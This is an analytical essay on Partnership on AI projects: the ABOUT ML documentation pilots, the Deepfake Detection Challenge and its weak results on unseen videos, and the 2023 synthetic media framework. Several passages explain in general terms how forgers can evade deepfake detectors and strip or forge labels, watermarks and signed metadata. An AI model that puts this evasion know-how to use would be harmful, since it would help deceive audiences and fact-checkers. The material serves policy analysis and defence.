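
The same record could hurt the housing association. If the system ranked a gas leak reported in Polish below a dripping tap, the tenant's lawyer could use the 19% figure to show that the association knew about the problem. Without the test, the lawyer would not have that evidence, but the tenant would be in just as much danger.

The central difficulty for ABOUT ML is that the company documenting a system does the work and takes the risks, while much of the benefit goes to customers, auditors and people affected by the system. Its staff have to find the time. The documentation may reveal trade secrets or help attackers find weak points. The company also faces legal risk if the documentation is wrong, for example if one team writes that a system keeps no logs while another team's component does.

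The Partnership points out that documentation can also reduce legal risk, since a developer who clearly states a model's limits may have some protection if a customer ignores them. Keeping records has practical benefits for companies too. Practitioners who tried datasheets told researchers that they lost less knowledge when colleagues left and could train new staff faster, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

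The Partnership built its strategy on those benefits. It wanted organisations to start with internal documentation, which would give them a reason to pay for the necessary tools and staff time. They could then adapt the records for outsiders, after a public discussion with civil society, policymakers and users about what outsiders need. Finally, partner companies would lead the rest of the industry in adopting the practice. The Partnership wrote the 2021 document mainly for "individual champions", employees who might persuade their organisations to begin.

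ABOUT ML is weakest at moving companies from internal to public records. A company with good internal records already has most of the practical benefits, so publishing them mainly adds risk unless customers reward openness. The Partnership proposed adapting the public version partly to what organisations were willing to share. It argued that companies should not use trade secrets as a blanket excuse for leaving things out, but it could not overrule those that did.

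The World Economic Forum (2021) compared model documentation to the label on a packet of biscuits, which lists the ingredients without giving away the recipe. The comparison answers the worry about trade secrets well, but food companies print labels because regulators require them, and ABOUT ML had no such requirement behind it. Large buyers could partly make up for this. The Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Foundational Resource*, the project's library page, suggests that organisations buying machine learning systems use the reference document to find requirements for their requests for proposals. A hospital that refused to buy undocumented software, for example, would give suppliers a commercial reason to document it.

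The Partnership also warned that companies might bury important facts under trivial ones, or produce documents that, like terms of service, protect the company but barely inform users. Partly for this reason, it put more emphasis on the process of documentation, in which a team has to think about each question, than on the finished document.

### The three pilots

Before the pilots, research fellow Jiyoo Chang interviewed people about documentation in their organisations. At a Partnership on AI webinar, *ABOUT ML, The Value of ML Documentation* (2021), Chang reported that one of the biggest obstacles was persuading an organisation that documentation had value. Engineers could not do the work alone because they needed managers to allow time for it and executives to back it.

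The Partnership then worked with three organisations. The first was Biologit, an Irish start-up whose software collects drug safety information from medical journals. The Partnership's *Improving Documentation in Practice* reports that the company had already produced extensive documentation with the help of ABOUT ML, but its staff were still unsure what they were documenting, why and for whom. Over several months, in 2022 or earlier, they attended workshops every two weeks, kept a weekly online diary and answered three surveys.

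 Bruno Ohana, the chief technology officer, said afterwards that the documents were becoming "more targeted and more relevant".

The second pilot was with the Centre for Humanitarian Data, part of the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA). The centre runs a voluntary peer review of models that predict humanitarian crises. Aid organisations submit a model with a model card, and volunteer experts review its technical quality and ethics. The Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML in Practice* (2023) describes four workshops on improving this process.

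These workshops exposed the incentive problem. Organisations that submitted models worried about bad publicity and might leave unflattering facts off the model card. They found the card tedious to complete and did not have to act on the reviews. Reviewers worked in their spare time and often could not tell whether their advice had made a difference. Even a humanitarian body with no product to sell had trouble getting candid documentation from people who feared for their reputation and funding.

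*ABOUT ML in Practice* (Tanjaya, 2024) describes the third pilot, which concerned how Intuit, a large financial software company, reviews proposed uses of AI. Intuit wanted to automate much of its documentation. Its staff had to chase individual team leaders for information about models and data, and its legal and responsible AI team wanted to see all the company's models in one place.

*Documentation for Better Transparency* (Tanjaya, 2024) compared the three organizations. All three complained about the difficulty of keeping documents up to date. One Biologit employee said that most documents were written ad hoc, often long after a release. Biologit and OCHA also struggled to decide who their readers were and how to explain technical matters to them.

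Participants rated four demands of documentation from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). All three teams rated time as high and direct spending, such as new software, as low or very low. Biologit and OCHA also rated effort as high. Tanjaya reports no hours or sums of money, so another company could not use the results to budget for the work. Employees' time also costs money, so low direct spending does not make documentation cheap.

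The pilots are better evidence of obstacles than of results. Only three people answered OCHA's first survey and four answered the next. When the Partnership asked whether the pilot had helped the organisation achieve its goals, one participant answered "Not yet", and another said the team still had to put the new ideas into practice. The pilots also focused on documents for staff and product users and did not examine regulators' needs in depth, so they tested the first step of the Partnership's strategy much more than the second.

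### From ABOUT ML to foundation models

The project produced a usable set of questions, and the White House cited the project in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as an effort to turn principles into practice. But three small pilots could not provide the evidence the Partnership had wanted before declaring best practices. In September 2026 the library page still listed a "playbook" of templates and guides as forthcoming.

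In 2024 Tanjaya announced that the next phase would support the Partnership's guidance on deploying foundation models, including a template for documenting them. The Partnership on AI's annual report for 2025 does not mention ABOUT ML, though it lists a study of how developers document the impacts of foundation models. The shift to foundation models made sense because many of the original questions assume that a system has a definite purpose and a dataset that its makers can describe, and a general-purpose model trained on a large part of the web has neither.

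Model cards have remained in use after the project ended. By 2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were publishing model cards, or longer documents called system cards, with their main models. The companies still had wide discretion over what to include, as OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had shown.

Standards bodies were meanwhile working on machine learning documentation, which ABOUT ML had taken up in 2019. In September 2025 the European standards organisation ETSI published *Guidelines for Documentation of AI-enabled Systems* (2025). That month the US standards agency NIST circulated its *Extended Outline* (2025) for a standard on documenting datasets and models, and asked reviewers which parts of its templates should be required, recommended or merely informative. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) argues that practitioners still had less adequate guidance for machine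 learning than for ordinary software.

The EU's AI Act has begun to change the incentives by requiring most developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. A company in Europe now takes a legal risk by documenting too little, not only by documenting too much. Developers must publish a summary of the training data, but the other required information goes mainly to regulators and to businesses that build on the models.

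## The Deepfake Detection Challenge and its steering committee

While the Partnership was asking researchers to consider misuse before publishing, it also helped with a technical defence against one kind of misuse. The Deepfake Detection Challenge was a contest for software that can tell manipulated videos from genuine ones. Facebook, now Meta, announced it on 5 September 2019 with the Partnership, Microsoft and researchers from eight universities. Amazon later contributed $1 million in cloud computing credits, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook detection challenge winners spot deepfakes with 82% accuracy*.

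Forensic experts can examine a single important video by hand, but people upload hundreds of thousands of videos to large platforms every day. Software could check them all, but it has to learn from examples, and the public collections of deepfakes were small. Most of these collections also showed people who had not agreed to have their faces altered.

### How Facebook made the videos

Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020), in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, describe how Facebook built a larger collection. The company paid 3,426 actors, who agreed to let software manipulate their faces, and filmed them indoors and outdoors without professional lighting. This produced 48,190 videos, or about 38 days of footage. Facebook only had enough time and computing power to use 960 of the actors in the finished dataset.

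Most of the fakes, like most public deepfakes at the time, were made with a type of neural network called an autoencoder. The network has one encoder, which reduces a picture of a face to features such as pose and lighting, and two decoders, each of which learns to redraw one person's face. To put Anna's face into a video of Ben, the software runs each frame through the encoder and then through Anna's decoder, which draws her face with Ben's pose and lighting.

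Each pair of people needs its own network, which takes about a day to train on one graphics processor. Training every possible pair among the first 857 actors would have taken almost 1,000 years of processor time. Facebook therefore trained only 6,683 pairs, matching people who looked alike, which also gave better results. It made other clips with different methods, including Nirkin and colleagues' FSGAN, and kept some poor fakes to represent those made with little effort.

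The contest used three sets of ten-second clips, with different actors in each.

| Set | Clips | Share fake | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 119,154 | 84% | Teaching the detectors |
| Public test | 4,000 | 50% | Ranking entrants on a public leaderboard during the contest |
| Hidden test | 10,000 | 50% | Choosing the winners |

Facebook altered about 79% of its own test clips further, for example by blurring them, changing the frame rate or moving text across the picture. The hidden test included alterations that entrants had not seen before, such as the dog-face and flower-crown filters popular on social media. Half of the hidden test's clips were videos from the internet, some of them deepfakes, rather than footage of the actors.

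### The scoring rule, the prizes and the entries

Entrants submitted code that gave each clip a probability of being fake. The contest ranked them by log loss, which is the average of −ln(*p*) over all clips, where *p* is the probability the code gave to the correct answer. Lower scores are better.

The penalty rises steeply for confident mistakes. If a clip is fake, a detector that puts the chance of a fake at 90% gets a penalty of 0.11, one that puts it at 50% gets 0.69, and one that puts it at 10% gets 2.30. A detector that assigns 99.9% to its answer on each of ten clips and gets nine right has an average penalty of 0.69, the same as one that assigns 50% every time. A detector that assigns 80% each time and gets only eight right does better, with an average of 0.50.

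The prizes totaled $1 million, of which the winner received $500,000 (Fortune, 2020). Entrants could take part without sharing their models, but they had to release their work as open source to receive a prize, according to Facebook AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge launches with new dataset and Kaggle site*. By the time entries closed on 31 March 2020, 2,114 teams had submitted 35,109 models. Those teams had 2,904 members, according to Albumentations' *Deepfake Detection Challenge*.

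Many entrants complained that the rules on using outside data were ambiguous, according to Synced (2020). Facebook tried to catch one forbidden shortcut by putting the logos of YouTube deepfake channels on some genuine test videos, so that a model that had learned to associate those logos with fakes would misclassify those videos.

### Why the scores fell

Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that the best model on the public test was 82.56% accurate, while the best on the hidden test was 65.18% accurate. The hidden-test winner, by the machine learning engineer Selim Seferbekov, had placed fourth on the public test with about 82%. The model that led the public test fell to 905th place on the hidden test, with about 57%, according to *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021). Some news reports gave the winners' accuracy as 82%, as did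 Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, in remarks to Engadget, but that figure applied only to the easier public test.

The scores fell mainly because the detectors had learned to recognise Facebook's fakes rather than fakes in general. Dolhansky and colleagues report that the winner's log loss was 0.20 on the half of the hidden test made from the actors' footage, although the actors were new to the detector. On the other half, which came from internet videos, it was 0.66, barely better than the 0.69 for answering 50% every time. The internet fakes could come from any software and any source, so clues that worked on Facebook's clips were often missing. The public leaderboard may also have overstated how well the models worked, because teams submitted about 17 models each on average and could keep whatever raised their score, even if it worked only on those 4,000 clips.

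Dolhansky and colleagues were more hopeful, noting that models that did well on Facebook's clips also tended to do well on internet videos. The detectors ranked internet videos by how likely they were to be fake considerably better than chance. But about 40% of the final submissions scored worse than 0.69, the score they would have got by answering 50% for every clip.

### What 65% accuracy means on a large platform

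Half the test clips were fake, but most videos people upload are genuine. Suppose a platform receives a million videos, 1% of them fake, and its detector correctly classifies 65% of the fake videos and 65% of the genuine ones.

| | Flagged as fake | Passed as genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 6,500 | 3,500 | 10,000 |
| Genuine | 346,500 | 643,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 353,000 | 647,000 | 1,000,000 |

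Only 6,500 of the 353,000 flagged videos are fake, or 1.8%. If the platform labelled all of them as manipulated, it would wrongly accuse more than 50 people for each fake it caught. If it sent them to human reviewers instead, the reviewers would need almost 5,900 hours at a minute per video, and they would not see the 3,500 fakes that the detector missed. Even a detector that was right 99% of the time would flag as many genuine videos as fake ones, 9,900 of each.

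A platform can set its detector to flag only the most suspicious videos. When the winning model was set to catch 10% of the fakes among the internet clips, 98% of the clips it flagged were fake. If half of the internet clips were fake, as in the test overall, the same setting on the million videos would catch about 1,000 fakes and raise about 2,000 false alarms. A third of the flagged videos would be fake, which reviewers could manage, but the platform would miss the other 9,000 fakes.

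These figures may overstate how well the detectors work, because Dolhansky and colleagues thought that fewer than one video in a million might be a deepfake. Schroepfer told Fortune that an imperfect system could still deter less skilled people and reduce the work of human reviewers. That is plausible for a strict setting, but it achieves much less than automatically identifying deepfakes. Facebook already had its own detector, and Engadget did not expect the company to use the winning models soon.

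### What the steering committee could decide

The Partnership announced its Steering Committee on AI and Media Integrity on the same day as the contest. It grew out of an expert group chaired by Facebook and WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video. By December 2019, according to the Partnership on AI's *On AI & Media Integrity*, the committee had nine member organisations:

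- the technology companies Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft;
- the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada and *The New York Times*;
- WITNESS, First Draft, which worked against misinformation, and XPRIZE, which runs prize contests.

The Partnership on AI announced that the committee and associated organisations would "independently" oversee the contest, including its governance and scoring. That independence was limited because Facebook paid for the contest, built the dataset and had a seat on the committee, alongside two other companies that supported the contest. But the companies were a minority on the committee, which gave journalists and human rights workers a way to question the engineers before the contest opened.

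WITNESS (2020) said the committee's remit covered the scoring and judging criteria, the use of the prize money and the terms for sharing entries. The committee was set up too late to have a say in how Facebook built the dataset. This was a serious gap, since the detectors failed largely because Facebook's clips differed from videos on the internet. WITNESS had joined the committee to press for tests that resembled the work of fact-checkers around the world, who often deal with partly faked videos that have lost quality through sharing.

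The Partnership credits the committee with helping to shape the scoring, the leaderboard, the entry requirements and the options for access to models. It does not record what Facebook had planned beforehand, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much the committee changed. The committee may have prompted the option to enter without sharing a model, which fits its concern about helping forgers. Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, cited the challenge as proof of the organisation's influence.

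The committee's clearest advice was that the winners publish papers about their methods but hold back the code and trained models for perhaps six months to a year. Trusted organisations would get a licence to use them immediately. This was close to the staged release that the Partnership would recommend for risky research in 2021, and would have given people detecting deepfakes a head start over forgers. Facebook instead kept its rule that prizewinners must release their work openly. Its June 2020 paper on the dataset, published less than three months after entries closed, already cited code repositories for at least four of the five winning teams.

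Facebook's Schroepfer argued for openness when he discussed releasing the data with VentureBeat. He said that giving people a reasonable starting point probably mattered more at that stage than worrying about attacks on detectors. The winning models were so weak on unfamiliar videos that forgers had little need to study them. Facebook also asked three universities to try to trick the models before releasing them. These tests could reveal weaknesses, but they gave journalists no time to use the detectors before forgers had them.

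### The Partnership's report on the contest

The Partnership published its own lessons on 12 March 2020, before the contest ended. Leibowicz (2020), who ran the Partnership's work on media, announced six insights with recommendations for future work in *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge*. The main message was that journalists, fact-checkers and civil society groups needed better access to detection tools, while people making malicious fakes had to be kept away from them.

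According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), the Partnership recommended that contest organisers use varied videos similar to what people encounter in practice, and involve outsiders early enough to influence the dataset. It wanted scoring rules that discourage overfitting and reflect how rare fakes are. It also suggested spending some of the prize money on better interfaces and on explanations that non-specialists can understand, such as boxes marking the altered part of a picture.

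Facebook's contest fell short of several of these recommendations. Dolhansky and colleagues devised a measure that counts false alarms more heavily because fakes are rare, but they used it only to analyse the results. They ranked entrants by log loss because their own measure gave very small, noisy values and they only needed to compare entrants with each other. Log loss alone decided the winners, so a team gained nothing by making its detector easier for a journalist to use or understand.

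### The detection dilemma

It is difficult to give journalists access to detectors while keeping forgers out. Fact-checkers can use a detector to expose fakes, but forgers can use the same tool to test whether their fakes will be detected. The easier a detector is to obtain, the easier it is to evade, a problem Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya called the "detection dilemma". They developed their analysis in three workshops with ten people from the media, technology companies and human rights work.

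One common way to generate fake images is to train two neural networks against each other, one to produce fakes and the other to recognise them. A forger can use a good published detector as the second network and train the first until its fakes pass.

A forger who can only submit videos and see the results can keep making tiny changes until one version passes. Against a detector that catches 99.9% of fakes, this would take 1,000 attempts on average if each version had the same independent chance of passing. A forger who learns from the failures may need fewer attempts, while versions that share an obvious flaw may all fail.

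Leibowicz and colleagues distinguish five levels of exposure.

| What the developer does | What a forger can do |
|---|---|
| Publishes the trained detector | Train a generator to defeat it |
| Lets anyone submit videos for checking | Submit altered versions until one passes |
| Publishes the design but not the trained model | Rebuild it, given enough skill, data and computing power |
| Gives vetted users a limited number of checks | Steal a user's account, until the unusual activity shows |
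| Keeps the detector private | Use a kind of fake it has not learned to recognise |

They tested these levels on invented characters, including a schoolboy who fakes videos of his classmates and the technical head of a state propaganda unit. The boy cannot defeat a detector himself, but he benefits if a researcher publishes a way to do it and a student adds it to a free video editor. The state unit can steal a journalist's password or build a copy of the detector, so restricting access mostly stops people with fewer resources.

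They proposed graded access to detectors. A small group of trusted organisations would have the strongest detectors and use them sparingly, because each visible result gives forgers information. Journalists and campaigners would get weaker versions, with a limited number of checks, through organisations such as First Draft that could vet them. If a local reporter received a video of a candidate apparently admitting to fraud, and the weaker tool gave no clear answer, the reporter could pass it up to a group with a better one. How far up it went would depend on how much harm the video might do.

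Stray, Ovadya and colleagues (2021) developed the idea further in *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology*, after a workshop that the Partnership held with WITNESS and about 50 organisations. They added training and technical support, because reporters need to know what a score of 0.7 means. They also proposed "detection on demand", in which people without forensic skills send a video to an allied group. WITNESS now runs a similar service, the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which links journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts.

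Graded access makes evasion harder, but someone has to choose which organisations to trust. Strict criteria could leave reporters in poorer countries with the weakest tools, but loosening them would let more forgers in. In 2020 the Partnership had offered itself as a possible neutral clearing house. A year later Stray and colleagues were still asking who should get access, what kind, and how to decide. Large companies also had little reason to share their best detectors, since each new user made a leak more likely and the benefit went to others.

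### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Fake videos are harder to detect now than in 2020. Facebook's fakes were altered recordings of real people, so a detector could look for traces where the new face met the original picture. Newer systems can generate an entire scene without an original recording. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, a Tech Policy Press review of cases handled by the Rapid Response Force, describes hyper-realistic long videos as outpacing detection. Suspected AI videos increased sharply during 2025, especially after Google released Veo 3 and OpenAI released Sora 2, which produce longer and more coherent scenes.

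The Force's experience is good evidence of what goes wrong in practice, but it does not give an error rate. People send it videos they could not verify themselves, so its cases are probably harder than average. Detectors can work very well on high-quality recordings similar to those they were trained on, but they lose accuracy when a video is blurred or compressed. This happens routinely as people share videos, and a forger can also do it on purpose.

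Progress in deepfake detection since the 2019 contest has disappointed some of its participants. *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) draws on interviews with 23 people, 13 of them from organisations that had worked on the contest or on the Partnership's later synthetic media framework. One interviewee, from civil society, was surprised by how little detection had improved. Another, from the media, had concluded from the contest that it would be "unethical to deploy deepfake detectors". Most interviewees still wanted the work to continue, and governments do too. The UK Home Office ran its own Deepfake Detection Challenge, with a live event in January 2026, according to CREST's *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge*.

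### Why the Partnership turned to disclosure

In May 2020, while Facebook was still evaluating the entries, the Partnership began to look beyond detection. It held workshops with about 40 people from journalism, human rights, technology and forensics. One expert there estimated that someone with unlimited access to a detector would need only a day to build a generator that could fool it. *Manipulated Media Detection Requires More Than Tools*, the Partnership's report on the workshops, concluded that detectors were too inaccurate to be the only basis for deciding what to do about a video. It called for ways to trace where a video came from and how it had been edited, including a search engine that finds earlier copies.

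A perfect deepfake detector would also miss many misleading videos. In 2019 someone made the American politician Nancy Pelosi appear drunk by slowing down a video of her, an edit that requires no AI. Of the fact-checked coronavirus videos that First Draft collected, 59% were existing footage that people had reworked or presented in a false context. The detector would also flag a film's special effects, although they deceive nobody.

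A company that sells a video generator can disclose that its videos are synthetic by building in a watermark or attaching a record of how each file was made, and platforms can then check for either. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya argued that finding a signature a toolmaker added on purpose is far easier than guessing from the picture whether software produced it. App stores could encourage this by accepting only tools that add such a signature.

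This approach also suited the Partnership better. It has no authority over forgers, but its partners include companies that build generators and organisations that publish or host videos. It can ask them to mark and label synthetic content, as it did in its 2023 framework for synthetic media. Disclosure works against people who rely on ordinary apps, such as the schoolboy in the 2021 paper. A propaganda unit that builds its own generator can leave out the mark, so journalists still need detectors for some of the most dangerous fakes.

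## The synthetic media framework: what it asks and of whom

The Partnership on AI published its advice on disclosing synthetic media, *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, on 27 February 2023. It contains 20 numbered practices for three groups: builders, who make the tools; creators, who make the content; and distributors, who publish or host it. An organisation can belong to more than one group. A social media company that offers its users a face filter, for example, is both a builder and a distributor.

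The framework covers images, audio and video, mainly the kind realistic enough to fool an average person. It is not aimed at AI-written text, although the Partnership thought some of the advice might help there. The Partnership also recognised that crude fakes, such as sexual images of a real person, can do harm.

### From a code of conduct to suggested practices

The project began as a "Synthetic Media Code of Conduct". The Partnership on AI's *PAI Developing Ethical Guidelines for Synthetic Media* announced that WITNESS, Adobe and Microsoft would help lead it. By the summer of 2022, the Partnership's staff had held seven group meetings and more than 25 sessions with individual stakeholders, according to *PAI Seeks Public Comment on the Synthetic Media Code of Conduct* (2022). Anyone could then comment on a draft until 9 September.

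The web edition of the Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* describes the process in a list of questions and answers. The steering committee on media integrity and a separate working group each met every two weeks. More than 50 organisations took part, including start-ups, social media platforms, newsrooms, human rights groups and universities, but the Partnership had the main say over the wording. It deliberately limited the role of policymakers. Leibowicz explained in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?* (2024) that this was partly because policymakers were paying less attention to the subject when the Partnership took it up in 2019.

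The draft for public comment, the Partnership on AI's *Synthetic Media Code of Conduct* (2022), differed from the final version in several important ways.

| Subject | Draft, summer 2022 | Final version, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection by platforms | Publish detection rates and error rates | Use reasonable methods to find harmful content |
| Builders' data | Share relevant data with people who build detectors | Support research on what data to share |
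| Policies on synthetic media | Follow, enforce and report on them | Follow them and seek to enforce them |
| Consent, for creators | Ensure that the people depicted give informed consent | Explain how they gave it, except in reasonable art, satire or expression |
| Removal or labelling by platforms | Act on content that is harmful and intentionally misleading | Act on content that is harmful |

Most of these changes weakened the code. The Partnership had asked the public how to make it more concrete, but then dropped one of its most concrete duties, publishing detection and error rates, which outsiders could have used to compare platforms. The last change strengthened the code, since a platform can rarely prove what an uploader intended.

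WITNESS took part from the start. In a blog post the day after the launch, it argued that people cannot be expected to recognise synthetic media without signals from those who make and share it, and that creators should not be the only ones accountable for harm. The division into three groups reflects this view. WITNESS wanted the framework to address threats described by at-risk communities, which it had consulted in workshops in Brazil, sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. It also stressed that the framework was no substitute for legislation.

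That June, WITNESS (2023) recommended that human rights and accessibility shape the design of watermarks and labels, and that platforms' rules on satire follow international standards on freedom of expression. The framework's 20 practices mention privacy several times but never refer to human rights standards.

The Partnership on AI's *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media* names the first ten supporters:

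- Adobe, OpenAI, TikTok and the dating app Bumble;
- the public broadcasters BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada;
- Synthesia and D-ID, which make AI video tools, and Respeecher, which clones voices;
- WITNESS.

Google, Meta and Microsoft joined later, although Microsoft had helped to lead the project. Five more organisations then joined, bringing the total to 18, according to Meedan, a technology nonprofit and one of the five. The others were Code for Africa, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Thorn, and Truepic, which authenticates images.

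### What the Partnership asks of everyone

The first three practices apply to all three groups. The groups should work together on research, technical solutions, public education and policy proposals to counter harmful uses. They should study which uses are responsible and which are harmful, and share what they learn. When someone uses synthetic media to cause harm, the groups should take reasonable steps to limit that harm.

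The Partnership lists six techniques that people can use responsibly or harmfully, including inventing a realistic person, showing a real person doing something they never did, and removing an object from a genuine recording. Whether a use is harmful depends on its effect, since a film-maker and a fraudster may both fake a speech by a dead president.

A separate list contains 14 harms. Some involve deception for gain, such as fraud, extortion, market manipulation, espionage, and impersonating someone to obtain information. Others are attacks on people, including harassment, defamation, nonconsensual sexual content, and the exploitation of children. The list also covers unsolicited deceptive calls, disinformation, incitement to hatred or violence, election interference, and the mass creation of fake accounts to simulate public opinion.

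The list concerns what people do with synthetic media more than flaws in the systems that make it. In launch-day coverage by MIT Technology Review (2023), Ilke Demir of Intel pointed out that an image generator that always produces white people also does harm. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, which had left the Partnership in 2020, objected that the guidelines did not mention keeping toxic content out of training data. The Partnership later addressed part of this gap in *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025), which recommends checking training data to exclude child sexual abuse material.

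### The duties of builders, creators and distributors

Builders include companies that sell tools, open-source developers, academic researchers and app stores. The Partnership asks them to tell users what a tool can do and what risks it carries, publish rules for its use and try to enforce them. It also asks them to give creators and distributors ways to disclose that content is synthetic, and to do their best to build hidden signals into their models and output. It wants builders to make manipulation as detectable as possible "without stifling innovation in photorealism". Builders have to decide how to balance these aims, which can conflict.

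The Partnership distinguishes between two kinds of disclosure. Direct disclosure is something the audience can see or hear, such as a label, a note giving context or a spoken disclaimer. Indirect disclosure is embedded in the content or its file, and mainly informs the organisations that handle the content. A platform that finds an indirect disclosure can use it to show a direct one. The framework listed "watermarking" under direct disclosure, although many watermarks are invisible. The Partnership's *Building a Glossary for Synthetic Media Transparency Methods* later separated visible watermarks from invisible ones.

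Creators, from studios to hobbyists, should disclose synthetic elements, especially if not knowing about them would change how people perceive the content. They should also tell their audience how they obtained informed consent from the people depicted. The draft directly told creators to get consent, whereas this wording only implies that they have it. The framework does not define informed consent beyond stating that it should suit the product and context.

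All distributors should publish a policy on synthetic media and disclose synthetic content from others when they "confidently detect" it. Their other duties depend on how much editorial control they have.

Broadcasters and other media organisations, which mostly publish their own material, have the stricter duties. They should label harmful synthetic media clearly enough that no reasonable viewer could take it for real, and correct mistakes promptly. They should also make sure that both the creator and the people depicted consent to distribution, even if those people have agreed to the content being made. For example, someone who lets a charity clone their voice for a training video has not necessarily agreed to let a broadcaster air it on television.

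Social media platforms and others that mostly host other people's content have no duty to check consent. They should look for harmful synthetic media, using technology, staff and reports from users. When they find it, they should label it, show it to fewer people or remove it. They should also explain to users what synthetic content they allow.

### How labels, watermarks and signed metadata work and fail

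A visible label needs no special software, so it can reach everyone who sees the content, but it is also the easiest mark to defeat. Young, Vaughan and colleagues point out in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) that even novices can remove visible marks. People can also forge them. For example, an official caught on video taking a bribe could have an ally circulate a copy with a fake "AI-generated" label to make the genuine recording look false.

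An invisible watermark is a pattern in the content itself, too faint for people to notice. One method for speech converts the recording into a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment. It then makes small changes to the chart that encode a message in ones and zeros, repeats the message throughout the recording and converts the chart back into sound. A detector looks for the pattern and reads the message. Because the message repeats, cutting off the start of the recording does not remove it.

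However, ordinary processing can destroy such a watermark. Neural codecs, which compress speech and then use a neural network to rebuild it, may leave out the faint pattern because it contributes nothing to how the speech sounds. Chernin and Fetaya (2026), in *CRAW*, tested the method on 200 clips, using a detection score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed watermarks and false alarms. The method scored 0.998 after cropping, but only 0.077 after a neural codec called EnCodec. Their improved version, which they had not trained on EnCodec, scored 0.982 on that codec and 0.838 on the one where it did worst. The weakness is therefore partly fixable, but future phone and video-call software may still destroy a watermark that survives current versions.

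Signed metadata is a record attached to the file. It can include who made the content, what tool they used, and how they edited it. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft co-founded. The software that creates the record adds a cryptographic signature tied to the content. If anyone later changes either the record or the content, the signature no longer matches, so tampering is easy to detect. But anyone can remove the whole record, leaving a file that looks as if it never had one. A valid signature shows who vouched for the record, not whether the content is true, so the audience still has to decide whether to trust the signer.

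Young and colleagues recommend combining the last two methods. The watermark carries an identification number, and a copy of the signed record is stored online. If someone strips the record from the file, a platform can read the number, retrieve the stored copy and check it against the content. Young and colleagues still expect the most capable attackers, such as governments, to defeat every method they studied.

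They also warn against releasing watermark detectors publicly without safeguards, since attackers could exploit them in the same way as deepfake detectors. Yet the Partnership's framework encourages builders to make durable disclosure technology readily available and open source, which could make watermarks easier to remove.

### A cloned voice in an advertisement

Suppose a furniture chain wants an advertisement in the voice of a well-known actor. An advertising agency makes it with a voice-cloning tool and places it on a social media platform.

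The toolmaker should publish rules, for instance against cloning a voice without permission, and try to enforce them. It should warn the agency about the risks and do its best to put a watermark or signed metadata in every recording. But none of the practices for builders requires it to check that the actor agreed, so it has to do this only if its own rules require it.

The agency should get the actor's informed consent and explain publicly how it did so, perhaps in a note on its website. It should also disclose the cloning, because listeners would otherwise assume that the actor had read the script. A spoken line at the end would be enough. The agency still has to disclose the cloning if the toolmaker added no watermark and offered no way to label the recording. It can record the spoken line itself and add signed metadata with other software.

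The platform's job is easiest when the toolmaker and the agency have done theirs, because it can read the signal in the file and show a label. If the agency disclosed nothing, the platform can still label the advertisement as long as the toolmaker's watermark survived and the platform has the right detector. If neither company did anything, the platform has to rely on user reports, its staff and detection software. Under the framework, it only has to disclose what it confidently detects, so it can run an advertisement it is unsure about without a label.

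Later participants can make up for missing disclosure more easily than for missing consent, because a listener cannot hear whether the actor agreed. The platform should act on a complaint from the actor if the advertisement is harmful. A fake endorsement of a sham investment is plainly fraud. An unauthorised endorsement of a real sofa is less clearly harmful, because the closest entry on the list of harms is disinformation about an individual. However, the Partnership did not intend the list to be complete.

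If the agency also took the advertisement to a television channel that supported the framework, the channel should check before airing it that the actor had agreed to the broadcast. The platform could run an advertisement the actor never approved until someone complained.

### Case studies instead of audits

Organisations that support the framework join a group that discusses how to apply it. They agreed to attend one or two meetings in 2023, and they promise to contribute a case study or analysis each year. The Partnership does not audit or certify them. It compares the framework to a constitution rather than a set of laws, but nobody can enforce the framework's practices as courts can enforce a constitution.

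*From Principles to Practices* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2024) defended this design on behalf of the Partnership. Organisations wanted guidance while regulation could not keep up with the technology. The Partnership could not compel them to follow its advice, but it could insist on case studies, which civil society could use to hold them to account. Leibowicz and Cardona especially valued accounts of why an organisation had changed course. A company may well be more willing to write about its mistakes if no regulator will use them against it.

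The Partnership also argued that a fast-changing field needed flexible guidance, and promised to review the framework every year. In 2024 Leibowicz and Cardona listed planned revisions, such as advising people to use more than one method of disclosure and clarifying how synthetic something must be before it needs a label. But in August 2026 the web edition still had the 2023 text. The Partnership had instead put some of its newer advice, prompted by the case studies, in its separate 2025 recommendations.

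The main objection to the design is that outsiders cannot tell whether a case study reflects good practice or just good publicity. Each supporter chooses what to write about and largely decides how to present it. A company could describe one carefully labelled project and leave out many unlabelled ones, and its case study would still be accurate. Leibowicz and Cardona accepted much of this criticism. They acknowledged that technology companies often promote voluntary rules to stave off government regulation, and doubted that a voluntary exercise would make enough difficult decisions public.

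Case studies are useful for learning how an organisation reasons about a hard decision, but they are poor evidence of how often it follows the framework. Measuring that would require figures such as the share of its output that carries a working watermark. The 2025 recommendations, which are also voluntary, come closer to providing such evidence by calling for regular compliance reports and internal audits, and by suggesting that organisations consider outside verification where the stakes are high.

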